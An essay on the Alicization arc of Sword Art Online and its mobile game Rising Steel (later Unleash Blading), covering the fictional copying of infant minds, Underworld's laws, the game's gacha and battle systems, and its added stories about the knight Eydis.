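# Sword Art Online: Alicization Rising Steel and its story of artificial souls

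## The story before the game: how Alicization raises artificial souls (2012 to 2019)

*Sword Art Online: Alicization Rising Steel* was a free role-playing game for mobile phones. The Japanese publisher Bandai Namco released it in November 2019, renamed it *Unleash Blading* in October 2021 and closed it on 16 January 2023. The game retold and extended a story by the novelist Reki Kawahara, in which a Japanese defence project copies the minds of newborn babies and raises the copies as people inside a simulated world.

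Kawahara's *Sword Art Online* is a series of light novels (short illustrated novels, mostly for young readers) about people who enter virtual worlds through machines that take over all their senses. The Alicization arc fills volumes 9 to 18. Volume 9 came out in Japan on 10 February 2012, according to Sword Art Online Wiki's *Sword Art Online 9*, and the studio A-1 Pictures adapted the arc into 47 television episodes, which ran from October 2018 to September 2020. The hero is Kazuto Kirigaya, a teenager who goes by Kirito in games and once spent two years trapped in a game whose players really died. In Alicization he befriends Eugeo, a boy who cuts wood for his village, and Alice Zuberg, the village elder's daughter. Both come from Underworld and don't know that it is a simulation.

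### From a scan to a childhood

In volume 9, Kirito explains the technology to two friends in a Tokyo café, before he knows what it is for. Brain cells contain tiny hollow tubes called microtubules. In the story, these hold photons whose constant fluctuation is the mind. Rath, the company that pays Kirito to test its equipment, calls the whole pattern a fluctlight, from "fluctuating light". Kirito credits the underlying theory to an English scholar of the late twentieth century. This description fits Roger Penrose, who proposed with Stuart Hameroff that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules. Most neuroscientists doubt the theory, but Kawahara makes it true in the story and adds a machine that can read fluctlights.

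That machine is the Soul Translator, which can both read and write fluctlights. Kirito explains it using a drinking glass. When his friend looks at the glass, her fluctlight stores it in a form that the machine can copy. If the glass is then hidden and the machine writes the copy back, she will see a glass as convincing as the first. An ordinary virtual-reality headset would instead show her a three-dimensional model. Underworld consists of perceptions written in this way. Kirito says that in an early test he sat in a small room and didn't at first realise it was virtual.

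A machine that can read a whole soul can also copy it, and Rath's staff copied adults first. They kept the copies in "lightcubes", crystals made to hold a fluctlight. According to Otapedia's *Project Alicization 1/4*, a fan encyclopedia entry, every adult copy collapsed within three minutes of activation because it could not cope with being a copy. The staff then tried copying people with most of their memories blocked, hoping to keep their skills, but a copy that could not remember having an ability no longer had it.

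So Rath turned to newborns, who have almost no memories and no settled sense of who they are. The staff scanned twelve of them and, according to Otapedia, found that their fluctlights were the same, with no differences in personality. They used these scans to make the soul archetype, an undeveloped template. Each copy of the template is an infant that someone has to raise. In the story, "bottom-up" AI means a mind that grows from a copied human soul, whereas a conventional program contains answers written by engineers.

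The infants needed a world to grow up in. Rath wanted to recreate modern society but lacked the computing power. An ancient society would have been simpler, and its inhabitants less likely to realize they lived in a simulation, but nobody at Rath knew enough history to build one. Rath settled for an invented land with magic, since magic could explain whatever didn't fit.

The first upbringing is the closest the plot comes to an actual experiment in child-rearing. According to *Underworld*, a fan-written history of the simulation on the Sword Art Online Wiki, four Rath employees enter it and raise sixteen children in two households of eight. They teach them to read and write, grow crops, keep animals, and tell good from evil. When the children reach eighteen and start families, the employees leave by staging an epidemic. The population then grows quickly. If each couple had five children,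 the sixteen founders would have 625 descendants in the fifth generation, close to the wiki's figure of 600. By Kirito's time, about 80,000 people live in the Human Empire, the larger of Underworld's two realms.

One of the four employees was greedy and domineering, and passed these traits on to one or two of the children, whose descendants became the landowning nobles. If all sixteen children grew from one template, the difference must have come from upbringing, which seems to be the story's point. But the wiki also refers to the nobles' "genes", as though egoism were inherited. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so Alicization isn't a clear case for nurture over nature.

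This is practical only because the Soul Translator can speed up a fluctlight and the simulated world together, so a person inside lives through far more time than passes outside. Otapedia puts Underworld's clock at 5,000 times the real one, which would fit eighteen years of childhood into about 32 hours. Even at 1,000 times, they would take only six and a half days. The four employees playing parents would still have lived through all eighteen years.

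Kirito tells his friends that his employer, Rath, gave him a very different figure, a maximum of a little over three times normal speed. At that rate his three-day test felt like nine or ten days, which Rath has blocked from his memory. Yet the opening of volume 9 shows him in Underworld as an eleven-year-old who has grown up beside Eugeo and Alice. If he lived all eleven years in those three days, the clock ran at more than 1,300 times normal speed, and Rath had either misled him or left out most of what it knew.

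### Wanted: someone who can break a rule

Lieutenant Colonel Seijirou Kikuoka of Japan's Self-Defense Forces runs the project from the *Ocean Turtle*, a floating research station that officially studies the sea. He wants minds that can control unmanned weapons in place of soldiers, so they must be able to adapt to what they encounter and to kill. In the anime's sixth episode, his staff report that they have made people, but that these people are useless for this purpose because Underworld has no murder and, as far as they can see, no crime at all.

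The reason is the Taboo Index, the law of the Human Empire. It was written by Quinella, who is called Administrator in most of the story. A descendant of nobles, she founded the ruling Axiom Church, discovered the system's administrator commands and made herself close to a god. She banned violence for a selfish reason. Killing people raises the killer's authority within the system, and she feared that an orphan whom nobody had taught right from wrong would discover this and overtake her. Later editions covered more and more of ordinary life, with clauses on diseased swamps, how many animals a hunter may take and plants that harm livestock. People who followed the Index had few problems, and so had little reason to think.

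Alice breaks the Index at eleven. The three children go into a cave to fetch ice for their lunches, take the wrong tunnel back and come out at the edge of the Dark Territory, the other realm, which the Index forbids them to enter. An Integrity Knight, one of the Church's guardians, shoots down an enemy rider overhead. The man falls near the cave mouth and reaches out for help. Alice moves towards him. When Kirito shouts, she tries to stop but trips, and one palm lands on the black gravel beyond the line. A pale face appears in a purple circle near the ceiling, announces a "singular unit" and vanishes. The next day the knight, Deusolbert, lands his dragon in the village square to arrest her. Kirito protests that only her hand touched the ground. "And what else is necessary?" the knight replies, and he has Alice's father put the restraints on her.

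Sword Art Online Wiki describes the breach as accidental. Alice's fall certainly was, but her first steps are harder to call an accident. She was walking towards a dying enemy across a border she had learned from infancy never to cross, and for a second or two the man mattered more to her than the law did. Eugeo, by contrast, loves Alice and agrees with every reason Kirito gives for saving her, but he cannot move. He feels a stabbing pain behind his right eye, his vision turns red, and a voice in his head tells him that disobedience is forbidden.

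Rath has been waiting for a breach like Alice's, but accelerated time makes it very hard to catch. Less than a day passes in Underworld between her fall and her arrest. Underworld is running at 5,000 times normal speed, so the staff outside have about seventeen seconds to catch it.

### Synthesis and the seal of the right eye

The Church spares Alice's life, but Quinella puts her through synthesis, which suppresses a person's memories and turns them into an Integrity Knight. When Kirito and Eugeo meet Alice again years later, she is Alice Synthesis Thirty, a sincere defender of the Church who recognises neither of them. In the anime, another knight, Eldrie, begins to weep when Eugeo tells him the name of Eldrie's mother, and a purple crystal starts to come out of his forehead. The knight Bercouli turns out to be the hero of a legend Eugeo heard as a child, in which he creeps up on a sleeping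 white dragon to steal its sword. After becoming a knight, Bercouli went back and killed the dragon, with no memory of having met it.

Quinella chose both strong swordsmen and people who broke the law for synthesis. That ought to worry Rath, because the company is searching for residents who can disobey, and the Church finds them first and makes them into enforcers. Some of the perfect order that the staff observed from outside may have come from the Church removing people who broke the law.

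The seal of the right eye, the pain that Eugeo felt in the square, stops everyone else. The pain grows worse as a person persists, and anyone who goes through with the act loses the eye. Eugeo loses his as a student at a sword academy, when two nobles, Raios and Humbert, trap two younger students and prepare to assault them in front of him. The nobles have worked out that the Index gives him no right to interfere. His eye bursts as he draws his sword, and he cuts off Humbert's arm. Later, Kirito tells Alice what the Church did to her, and she loses her eye when she says aloud that she will no longer obey it.

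Raios fails in another way. Kirito wounds him badly in the same fight, and he must choose between obeying the Index and staying alive. He can't do either. He lets out an inhuman wail, freezes and dies. His case is a good argument against equating obedience with goodness, since he had followed the law to the letter while using its gaps to torment people. It also gives Rath a practical reason to want something better, because a mind that locks up when two imperatives conflict would be unsuited to controlling a weapon.

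The plan still has a flaw. Rath wants a soldier who is free enough to kill but obeys orders. Eugeo and Alice break through the seal because they have judged an authority to be wrong, and a mind that can reject the Axiom Church can also reject the Self-Defense Forces. Nothing in either breakthrough suggests that a mind with this freedom would remain obedient.

In the last stage of the design, the armies of the Dark Territory will invade the Human Empire at a set time. Volume 13 calls this war the final stress test. Sword Art Online Wiki gives the four human empires about 2,000 soldiers in total, and the story has at least thirty-one Integrity Knights to fight alongside them. The Dark Territory has roughly half the Human Empire's population, so perhaps 40,000 people, but far more of them fight. Kirito expects the knights and Administrator to lose, and every human in Underworld to die in agony.

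### The quarrel over what Underworld's people are owed

Kikuoka has a serious case for using artificial minds in war. Since the Cold War, the public in rich countries has grown less willing to see soldiers die, and states with large budgets, above all the United States, have invested in uncrewed weapons. Japan's ban on arms exports left its own industry weak. When Japan bought weapons from America or developed them jointly, it got older technology while its partner kept the best. A domestic artificial mind would end that dependence, and each one in the field would replace a person who might have been killed. In the anime, Kikuoka admits he has worked towards this since the development of the NerveGear, the headset behind the game that trapped Kirito. On this view, somebody will build such weapons whatever Japan does, and an officer's first duty is to the men and women he sends out.

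Asuna Yuuki, Kirito's girlfriend, exposes the project's purpose. She boards the *Ocean Turtle* disguised as the assistant of Rinko Koujiro, a scientist Kikuoka has invited, and works out from his briefing that he means to produce minds that can kill. Rinko feels guilty because she once helped her lover Akihiko Kayaba, who built the death game, and after the briefing she apologises to Asuna. Asuna answers that Kayaba cannot be forgiven, but that she is thankful for the days she spent with Kirito inside his game. Her answer also bears on the people of Underworld, because if time in a virtual world counts as part of a life, then they have lives too, even though they have never lived anywhere else.

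Kikuoka's method makes this hard for him to deny. He needs minds as flexible as human ones, and he gets them by starting from human infants. The better the project works, the weaker his grounds for treating its products as equipment. He can still say that a Japanese soldier's life comes before an artificial one. Many governments similarly rank their own soldiers above foreigners, but they do not usually breed those foreigners to fight in their soldiers' place.

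The copying raises ethical problems even before any war. Newborns can't consent to a scan, and though the scan may not harm the baby, it starts a second life in a world where its makers have scheduled an invasion. The failed adult copies are worse. If a fluctlight is a soul, each of those tests created someone who lived for up to three minutes and spent them finding out that he was a duplicate. Quinella later repeats the mistake inside Underworld. With her own memory nearly full, she copies it into a young girl, and both minds begin to break down because the other exists. The girl's mind fails first, and the system's error-correction program takes over her body, becoming Cardinal, an enemy with the same powers as Quinella.

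In a January 2023 Goodreads review of volume 10, Khari credited Kawahara with taking on the copying of babies' souls and the question of whether an AI is alive, but found the treatment shallow and thought Asuna and Rinko served mainly as foils. That is a fair complaint about scenes in which one side explains and the other is shocked. It applies less to volume 13, where Kirito faces the hardest question and has no answer.

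Kirito is hanging from the outside wall of the Church's tower, with one hand on his sword and the other holding Alice, who would rather die than owe her life to a criminal. He asks whether she thinks nobles should be free to abuse innocent girls just because the Index doesn't forbid it. Alice replies that if people may redefine the law to suit their needs, nobody can keep order. Her answer is respectable, although Quinella implanted some of the conviction behind it.

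Kirito hides from her that his ally Cardinal, who is helping him overthrow Administrator, intends to reinitialise Underworld once she has full control. This would wipe out everyone in it, but Cardinal sees no other way to spare them the invasion. The argument for her plan is that if the slaughter is certain, a painless end is more merciful than an agonising one. Cardinal also belongs to Underworld herself, so she is not an outsider deciding whether other people live. Kirito cannot refute her, but he thinks of her plan as salvation through oblivion and keeps looking for an alternative. He is also ashamed that if he falls, he will wake up unharmed in a Soul Translator, whereas anyone else on the tower would die.

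Administrator falls and the reset never happens, but the invasion still comes and fills the second half of the arc. Prime Video's *Sword Art Online* lists one episode from that half as "The Final Load Test". By then, other people from the real world have to decide what Underworld is worth to them. In *Sword Art Online, Volume 17* (Kawahara, 2016), Lisbeth, a friend of Kirito's from his gaming days, pleads for the people of Underworld, arguing that they have the same souls as humans and so must be protected.

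## The 2019 release: what the game told and what the player did

Bandai Namco announced the game on 18 August 2019 at a fan event in Akihabara, Tokyo, between the two halves of the anime. Alex Mateo (2019), writing for Anime News Network, gave the Japanese title as *Alicization Braiding*. The Japanese spelling can also be read as "Blading", because Japanese doesn't distinguish l from r. "Blading" suits a game about swords, and Bandai Namco used it in the later title *Unleash Blading*. Ten days after the announcement, the company gave the Western title as *Rising Steel*, as Jennifer Sherman (2019) reported for the same outlet.

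The game launched on 19 or 20 November, depending on the time zone. Bandai Namco's press release, *Sword Art Online Alicization Rising Steel Launches Today for iOS and Android* (2019), gives the Tokyo date of 20 November, while the App Store entry in AppSpy's *SAO Alicization Rising Steel* gives the 19th. Apple's store had previously listed 11 December, so the game arrived three weeks early, although the player-guide site GamePress warned that it was not yet available in some regions. Japanese players had their own app. The global version came in six languages, including French, German and Spanish, which no earlier *Sword Art Online* mobile game had supported.

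Sources differ on who developed the game. MMOHuts' *Sword Art Online Alicization Rising Steel* lists WFS, the Japanese studio behind the mobile role-playing game *Another Eden*. Kotaku, using data from a general games database, lists Bandai Namco as both developer and publisher. WFS is more likely the developer, since databases often repeat the publisher's name when nobody has entered a studio.

### "Even though you're an AI"

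The game's story text, which MMOHuts reproduces, begins with Kirito waking in Underworld and meeting Eugeo the woodcutter. An unnamed speaker then tells someone, "Even though you're an AI…" and adds that although everything in this moment is only data, "a certain warmth and pain linger in the heart."

It isn't clear whose heart this is. If it is the AI's, the line means that a being made of data can feel. The claim is much weaker if the heart belongs to the speaker, presumably Kirito, since people can grieve for a character in a novel without supposing that the character feels anything. The stronger reading is true in the novels. Eugeo's mind grew from a copied human soul, so "simply generated by data" understates what he is.

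Producer Yasukazu Kawai, who had worked on *Sword Art Online* games for about six years, similarly attributed the Alicization arc's popularity to "lofty concepts like whether A.I. beings can develop souls." He made the comment in Pocket Gamer's 2020 *Interview with Sword Art Online*, where he also called the arc his personal favourite. Pocket Gamer ran the interview as a "Preferred Partner Feature", a form of paid promotion, and opened it with a plug for the game's giveaways, so Kawai had good reason to make the game sound thoughtful. His question also doesn't quite fit this story, because Underworld's people have souls from the start and the open question is how anyone ought to treat them.

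The shop descriptions left most of this out. The App Store text on AppSpy described "a tale of noble souls" and a quest to save Alice and Underworld from "new and dangerous threats". The enemies it named were Quinella, the Dark Territory's ruler Emperor Vector, and a goblin chief. It didn't mention Rath, the newborns or the weapons programme, so a newcomer would have taken Underworld for an ordinary virtual fantasy kingdom.

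Bandai Namco also advertised new stories. It described them as "approved by" Kawahara in an August overview published by Gematsu (2019). In the launch press release, it said Kawahara had "provided" them, which suggests he had a larger part in the writing. Kawai considered the original storylines the game's biggest attraction. He wanted them to complement the anime and the novels by filling in characters' pasts. One storyline introduced a new knight, Eydis.

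### Exploring and fighting

The game opens with Kirito and Eugeo running through a cave near the edge of human territory. In the novels, Alice broke the law in this cave years earlier. Kirito and Eugeo fight a band of goblins and its leader, which teaches the player the basic controls. The player then gets a free draw for characters.

After that, the main quest proceeds in chapters. Level Winner's *Sword Art Online Unleash Blading Beginner's Guide* describes three kinds of stage. Some only tell part of the story and reward the player for watching it the first time. Others go straight to a fight. The rest are field maps, which the player crosses from side to side, moving up or down between levels. Enemies interrupt at random, and a boss waits at the end. Each battle uses action points, which refill with time, so a player who runs out has to wait or eat an item called AP Recovery Bread. Finishing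 a chapter opens a harder version of it.

The player's role in the story is unclear. Bandai Namco's press release promised to drop players "into the middle" of the virtual world. The App Store text asked them to guide Kirito and Eugeo, while the Google Play text in AppFollow's *Sword Art Online Alicization Rising Steel* invited them to join the pair. The reviewer in MMOByte's *Sword Art Online: Alicization Rising Steel is Better Than I Thought it'd be* considered whether one plays as Kirito or with him, and settled on an unnamed companion who is also "not really there", which the reviewer found odd but effective. This role roughly resembles that of Rath's staff, who can also watch Underworld without living in it, though the game doesn't seem to have explored the resemblance.

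Battles are turn-based. A player fields four characters, with two more in reserve, and a timeline at the top of the screen shows who acts next. Touch Tap Play's *Sword Art Online Alicization Rising Steel* explains the six kinds of skill. Assault skills do the most damage, and Heal, Enhance and Debuff skills do what their names suggest. Each side also fills a gauge as it fights. Charge skills fill the player's own gauge faster, and Break skills drain the enemy's. Bandai Namco marketed this contest over the gauge as the "Spirit Battle System".

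When the gauge reaches 100 per cent, one character can perform an Incarnate Skill, the most powerful attack in the game. The name comes from the novels, where Incarnation is the power of a strong will to change Underworld directly, but in the game the skill depends on filling the gauge. The launch version of Eugeo has a Charge attack that adds 20 per cent, according to Level Winner's *Sword Art Online Unleash Blading Tier List*, so five of these attacks alone would fill an empty gauge. Alice's Break attack takes 50 per cent off the enemy's gauge.

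Most of the planning concerns the order of turns. When characters use skills of the same type (Assault, Break or Charge) one after another, the skills link and each has a greater effect. A player can make a character wait, or swap in one from the reserve, to keep a link going. An Incarnate Skill pushes the enemy back one place on the timeline. Every ally whose turn now comes before the next enemy's joins a "Switch Combination", in which they all use sword skills without spending magic points and finish with a joint attack.

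The game could play all this automatically, but not very well. Auto mode never makes a character wait, so it misses links that a person would set up. Level Winner advised against relying on it in the Ordinal, a mode where players fight other players' teams. Even so, many people evidently wanted to play less of the game by hand. In the second part of the Pocket Gamer interview, Kawai named skip tickets and automatic replays among the features that players' comments had influenced most. The MMOByte reviewer liked the look of the sword skills but skipped the animations about 90 per cent of the time.

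### Scouts, and what growing up meant

Players got most of their characters through random draws, which the game called scouts. Such draws are known as gacha, after Japanese capsule-toy machines. A scout produced a unit, a version of a character with its own picture, skills and statistics. Units were graded by stars, and the best at launch had four.

According to Level Winner's *Sword Art Online Unleash Blading Reroll Guide*, one draw at launch cost 25 diamond cubes, the premium currency, and eleven cost 250. The free draw after the goblin fight guaranteed a four-star unit. The first paid set of eleven was half price, at 125 cubes, but had no such guarantee, and each draw had a 3 per cent chance of a four-star.

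The odds were much worse for a player who wanted a particular character. When a scout featured a single new unit, GamePress put the chance of drawing it at 1.5 per cent. For a pair of new units, a version of Alice and one of Eydis, GamePress' *Should you Pull?* gave 0.75 per cent each. The table shows what those rates meant in practice, assuming that later scouts kept the launch prices and that every draw was independent.

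| What the player wants | Chance per draw | Chance in eleven draws | Draws for at least an even chance | Cost in cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any four-star unit | 3% | 28% | 23 | 525 |
| The only featured unit | 1.5% | 15% | 46 | 1,050 |
| One particular unit of a featured pair | 0.75% | 8% | 93 | 2,125 |

Level Winner's guides list prices only in cubes, so they don't show what a favourite character cost in money. Players could also earn enough cubes for the half-price set almost immediately by completing missions, and another 250 in a little under an hour of further play. Kawai said that by mid-2020 there was a free draw every day and a free set of eleven every week.

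Some players rerolled, which meant starting again until they got lucky draws. On an iPhone, they had to delete the app, download it again (AppSpy gives its size as about 3.7 gigabytes) and replay the goblin fight. Level Winner suggested rerolling until the free draw gave a favourite and the half-price one gave two more four-stars. At 3 per cent a draw, those two four-stars alone would come up about once in 24 attempts.

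Players strengthened their units mostly by collecting supplies. Units gained experience by fighting or by drinking water and holy water, and got more from water that matched their element. Other materials unlocked and improved their skills, and they could carry a weapon, armour and an accessory. Each unit had a maximum level, which a "limit break" raised by five, up to four times. Limit breaks required evolution crystals, which were scarce and came mainly from duplicates. If a scout produced a unit that the player already owned, the game automatically turned the second one into crystals.

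The guides describe no mechanic for raising a fluctlight, whether by bringing up a child, teaching a character right from wrong or shaping a mind in some other way. In the story, four Rath employees spent eighteen simulated years raising sixteen children. In the game, growth means levelling units, and Integrity Knights improve by drinking holy water. The guides also don't mention a unit ever refusing an order, although refusing orders is what makes Alice so valuable in the story. Characters comment during battle, and Level Winner says their lines sometimes contain good advice about when to heal or switch, but the player makes the decisions.

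### Alice as a prize

This system fits awkwardly with the story it delivers. Kawahara's plot is about people who make minds in order to use them, which is meant to appall the audience. The game sells random chances at likenesses of characters from that story, to be ranked and put to work. This criticism is an interpretation and does not appear in the players' guides, but they contain a good deal of evidence for it.

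Bandai Namco promised players rewards for reaching advance registration targets: 25 diamonds at 100,000, then a wooden training sword, then a uniform, and at 400,000 an Alice "ready for battle in their account." QooApp's *Sword Art Online Alicization Rising Steel is Now Available for Download!* reported that registrations had passed every target, so players received her. Of the first eight four-star units, Level Winner's tier list ranks Alice best and Tiese worst. Tiese, one of the two students Eugeo lost an eye defending, is last because she strengthens magic attacks, which too few of the other units used.

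The most uncomfortable detail is how the game treats duplicates. In the novels, copied adults break down when they discover they are copies, while in the game, the player uses a second copy of a character to improve the first. This is probably unintentional, since many gacha games do something similar with duplicates, and it would go unnoticed in a story about anything else.

The charge that players were doing to Alice what Rath did seems to be fully answered by the fact that a unit is only a representation. It consists of artwork, recorded lines and a set of numbers, so there is nobody in it to wrong. Unlike Rath's project, a scout doesn't create people who can suffer. Bookshops also sell likenesses of Alice, and no one thinks that buying volume 9 makes the reader an accomplice of Rath.

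A smaller complaint about the game's storytelling remains, which is that hours of comparing characters' attack values fit poorly with a plot about their dignity. How much this matters depends on how people played, and many plainly chose characters they liked rather than treating them as tools. When GamePress reviewed Alice and Eydis, who treat each other as sisters, its first reason for drawing the pair was that a player might like them and want to "bond them to your team". It also said Asuna was worth drawing for anyone who liked her, and counted her cute outfit in her favour. In a launch-week guide, QooApp's writer recommended Eugeo as a starting character but had no picture of him, having "prioritized waifu over practicality" ("waifu" is fan slang for a favourite female character).

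But this affection was also good for business. A player who wants Alice has to keep drawing until she appears, even after getting another strong magic attacker. New versions of her kept coming out, and GamePress counted the one in the sisters' scout as her fifth.

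## The added stories: lost memories, disobedience and copies of the dead, 2020 to 2022

Eydis Synthesis Ten, the knight who shared that scout with Alice, was created for the game. Bandai Namco introduced her in a trailer on 3 October 2019, according to Sherman, about seven weeks before launch. In the Pocket Gamer interview, Kawai said he had thought about how hard life must have been for Alice after the Church took her and put her through synthesis. The idea for Eydis came from wondering what might have happened if somebody "like an older sister" had supported Alice.

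Nearly everything else known about the added plots comes from TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki. It groups its notes by storytelling device and doesn't date the events, so their order within the story is much clearer than their order of release.

### An older sister for Alice

The advertising featured Eydis heavily, but the main quest gave her only two chapters. The trailer showed her fighting Eugeo on the 80th floor of the Church's tower, with Alice at her side. In the game, she waits on the 95th floor, where Kirito arrives with Alice unconscious on his back, soon after Alice lost an eye defying the Church. Eydis assumes that Kirito hurt her and attacks him.

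Her sword can pass through weapons and armour but not through flesh, so Kirito blocks it with his arm and knocks it away. She asks him to kill her and spare her the shame of losing. He refuses, and when she learns that he protected Alice, she forgives him. She leaves before Alice wakes, because Alice has had enough shocks that day. Later she tracks them to Alice's home village, where Alice has taken Kirito to save him from possible execution. She keeps this secret from the other knights.

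Kawai's idea gives Alice some happiness during her captivity, but it doesn't make the captivity any more acceptable. On Alice's first mission, Eydis fights goblins beside her and afterwards says she thinks of her as a little sister, which touches Alice. Their friendship may even help the Church, because it gives Alice, who can't remember her past, more reason to stay. Eydis never seems to intend this, and she takes Alice's side when Alice's wishes conflict with the Church's.

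### What synthesis left of Mary

Eydis had a real little sister, Mary, who had had a bad leg since childhood. The event "Think Hard and Your Wish Will Come True" goes back to Eydis's life as a travelling swordswoman, a profession she used as an excuse to search for a cure. Mary suspected the reason for these journeys and tried to talk her out of them. On one journey, a spider saved Eydis from sinking into a swamp. TV Tropes interprets the spider as a servant of Cardinal, who may have been considering Eydis as an ally against Quinella.

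Eydis tells the sleeping Mary that she would break even a Taboo to cure her. The game never makes clear which law she then breaks. When Bercouli, the commander of the Integrity Knights, comes to arrest her, she tries to run, sees she can't escape, and agrees to go quietly if he leaves Mary alone.

Synthesis then removes Mary from Eydis's memory, but much else survives. Eydis is still an expert with a sword. She still enjoys baths, which she first came to love at home with Mary, and her favourite room in the Church's tower is the Great Bath. She tries to be an older sister to newer knights, especially Alice, who reminds her of somebody she can't name. She also gets on well with Bercouli, the man who took her away.

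So the Church has kept Eydis, with her affection and skill, but removed her memory of the sister for whom she used them. This arguably makes synthesis worse than killing her and building a new knight, since Eydis is still there to suffer the loss even though she can't identify it. Mary, who has a bad leg, also loses the sister who was looking for her cure, although nobody accused Mary of anything. TV Tropes doesn't record what became of her.

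Other events gave similar histories to two more knights. Entokia was a miner whose boss, Aleo, cited the Taboo Index to make his men rest, a rare case of that law protecting somebody. When the mine began to run out, Aleo confided that the miners would go broke unless they found rarer stones. Entokia went looking, strayed too close to the Dark Territory and brought back a stone that proved he had broken the law. Nergius, who came from a noble family, learned to fight from his older sister Paulie. She encouraged him to win the Four Empires Unity Tournament, and he became a knight through his success. Aleo and Paulie meant well, but each unknowingly pushed one of the young men towards synthesis.

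"Memories of the Abyss", an event in at least two parts, is about what happens when the suppression fails. In Alicization, a knight's weapon keeps a kind of memory of what it came from, and a skilled owner can release that memory. Eydis's sword began as a stone at the bottom of a lake, too deep for sunlight. She first releases its memory on a mission with Bercouli against goblins. The technique leaves Bercouli almost blind and brings back fragments of her own past. She remembers that she has a sister she must reach, and she treats everyone in the way as an enemy, warning "Get any closer and I won't be so merciful", even though one of them is her commander.

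Bercouli is close to using his special technique, the Uragiri, when Cardinal calms Eydis through another spider. Eydis remembers nothing of the fight afterwards but feels she ought to apologise to Bercouli. Quinella forbids her to release the sword's memory near allies until she can control it.

Quinella left the knight with only fragments of her past, which certainly made her dangerous. Quinella could cite this as evidence that suppressing memories is safer for everyone, but a knight who remembered her whole past could at least have asked where Mary was. She would also have remembered who arrested her, so Bercouli might not have been much safer. Cardinal also leaves Eydis without her memories, even though she is Quinella's enemy. That may have been the only way to end the fight, but it means that both sides in the struggle over Underworld have now decided what Eydis may know about herself.

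The developers also based a unit on this breakdown. In her enhanced state, the "Memories of the Abyss" version of Eydis loses up to 30 per cent of her own health with each attack and recovers it when enemies suffer. She has duller eyes, a gloomy manner and a much more revealing costume. The costume weakens the event, because it's hard to take her despair seriously when the developers also use it to show off her figure.

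### A new name and an uneasy peace

On 3 October 2021 Bandai Namco announced that it would overhaul the whole game on 30 October, as QooApp's *TGS2021 SAO Livestream Reveals More Details on Alicization Braiding* (2021) reported. *Rising Steel* became *Unleash Blading*. The gaming news site GamerBraves (2021) attributed the change partly to new material from outside the arc that the anime had covered. Some came from *Progressive*, which returns to the death game of Kirito's past and had a film coming out. The rest came from *Moon Cradle*, Kawahara's continuation of Alicization.

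*Moon Cradle* spans volumes 19 and 20 of the series. Sword Art Online Wiki's *Sword Art Online 19* lists those volumes as its two parts, and the English audiobook of the first, Kawahara's *Sword Art Online 19* (2025), is subtitled "Moon Cradle". Morrissy's *Sword Art Online Unleash Blading Smartphone Game Announces Original Post-Alicization Story* mistakenly gives volumes 20 and 21.

The story takes place after the war between Underworld's two realms. The Human Empire and the peoples of the Dark Territory have signed a treaty and opened their borders to trade. A rebellion by the four human emperors has failed, and the nobility has fallen with them. A new Fundamental Law is in force alongside a revised Taboo Index. Kirito, a visitor from the real world, has become the Human Empire's leader in all but name. He expects another war because the Dark Territory's land is barren. To find its peoples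 a better place to live, he is trying to build a flying machine that could cross the mountains at the edge of the world.

The residents therefore have much more say over their lives than they did under Quinella, but they still depend on a benevolent outsider. Kirito wants them to flourish rather than to use them as Rath did, but he has experience of another world that nobody born in Underworld can match. His good intentions would do little to protect them if another outsider arrived with worse ones.

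Alice has already left for the real world. According to TV Tropes, Eydis questions Kirito until he convinces her that it is pleasant there, and then accepts the separation. Integrity Knights don't age, so she hopes to see Alice again. She lost Mary through an arrest and an erased memory, but this time she can at least choose to let a sister go. Kirito asks her to be a kind of ambassador to the Dark Territory, and she agrees at once.

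### Shirley learns to disobey

One of Eydis's duties there is to take bad news to an orphanage. Its patron was Lipia, a Dark Knight whom Eydis had once fought and nicknamed "Lippy". Lipia and her commander, Shasta, died defying Emperor Vector during the war. When a group of Dark Knights mocked their deaths, Eydis killed an entire battalion.

At the orphanage, a girl called Shirley takes Eydis for an intruder and attacks her. Shirley's name combines the first sounds of Shasta's and Lipia's. The adult carers left because of the war, so Shirley has been looking after the other children. When she learns who Eydis is, she challenges her again to avenge Lipia's earlier defeat, loses badly, and later asks Eydis to teach her.

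In "Eydis and the Orphanage Part 2", a hooded man threatens the other children to make Shirley go with him. The Dark Territory has no Taboo Index, but its people must obey the strong. Eydis frees Shirley by arguing that Lipia was stronger than this man, so Shirley doesn't have to obey him.

Nobody loses an eye by getting out of an order this way. Raios, a noble in Kawahara's novels, had already exploited gaps in the Index to torment students, and Shirley uses the same kind of freedom to escape a kidnapper. The giants' new chief also uses it when he rebels against Iskahn, the Dark Territory's leader, over the peace and Iskahn's engagement to the Integrity Knight Scheta. He can rebel partly because he sees diplomacy as weakness, and so no longer considers Iskahn the strongest. Residents may be almost unable to break a law they think binds them, but they can change their minds about whether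 it does.

If that is right, it weakens an inference in *Moon Cradle*. Somebody kills a resident of the human capital, and suspicion falls on a visiting goblin. All visitors accept rules that forbid murder, so killing someone should have destroyed the goblin's right eye. Kirito's council concludes that he is innocent because the eye is intact. He may well be innocent, but the intact eye shows only that he hasn't broken a rule he felt bound to follow.

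The giants' rebellion also bears on Rath's project, for which Kikuoka needed minds that could kill. The chief measures strength by willingness to kill, and dismisses Eydis because she has beaten many of his warriors without killing them. She calls him a coward for this, because dead enemies can never grow stronger and challenge him again. Then she defeats him too, and he agrees to negotiate, so mercy does more for peace than killing would have done. It is odd that Eydis argues for mercy, though, after what she did to the Dark Knights.

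### An order that outlived Quinella

Eydis recommends Shirley as the Dark Territory's first exchange student in the Human Empire. Shirley worries about leaving the younger children and goes only after Entokia, the former miner, agrees to look after them. She finds the Empire strange and discovers a gift for light magic, which can heal. But in the event series "Seal of the Right Eye", a group of assassins tries to kill her, hoping that her death will restart the war.

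The assassins catch Shirley with Eydis and hit Eydis with a poisoned dart. Shirley briefly blinds them with a burst of light. Eydis kills several but is weakening, and the surest way to stop the rest is to release her sword's memory. Quinella's order forbids this with Shirley so close. Quinella is dead and her Church no longer rules, but the seal still enforces the order. Eydis defies it, loses her right eye, covers the assassins in black fog and kills them all.

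Rath built Underworld to produce a resident who could break an order as Eydis does here. The company's first success, Alice, has already gone to the real world, and nobody outside seems to be waiting for Eydis. Her choice matters because she doesn't object to the order, whereas Eugeo and Alice broke the seal when they concluded that the law, or the Church, was wrong. The order is sensible, since Eydis once attacked her own commander under the sword's influence, and it exists to protect whoever is near her. This time that is Shirley, who would probably be killed if Eydis obeyed, so Eydis breaks the order to protect her.

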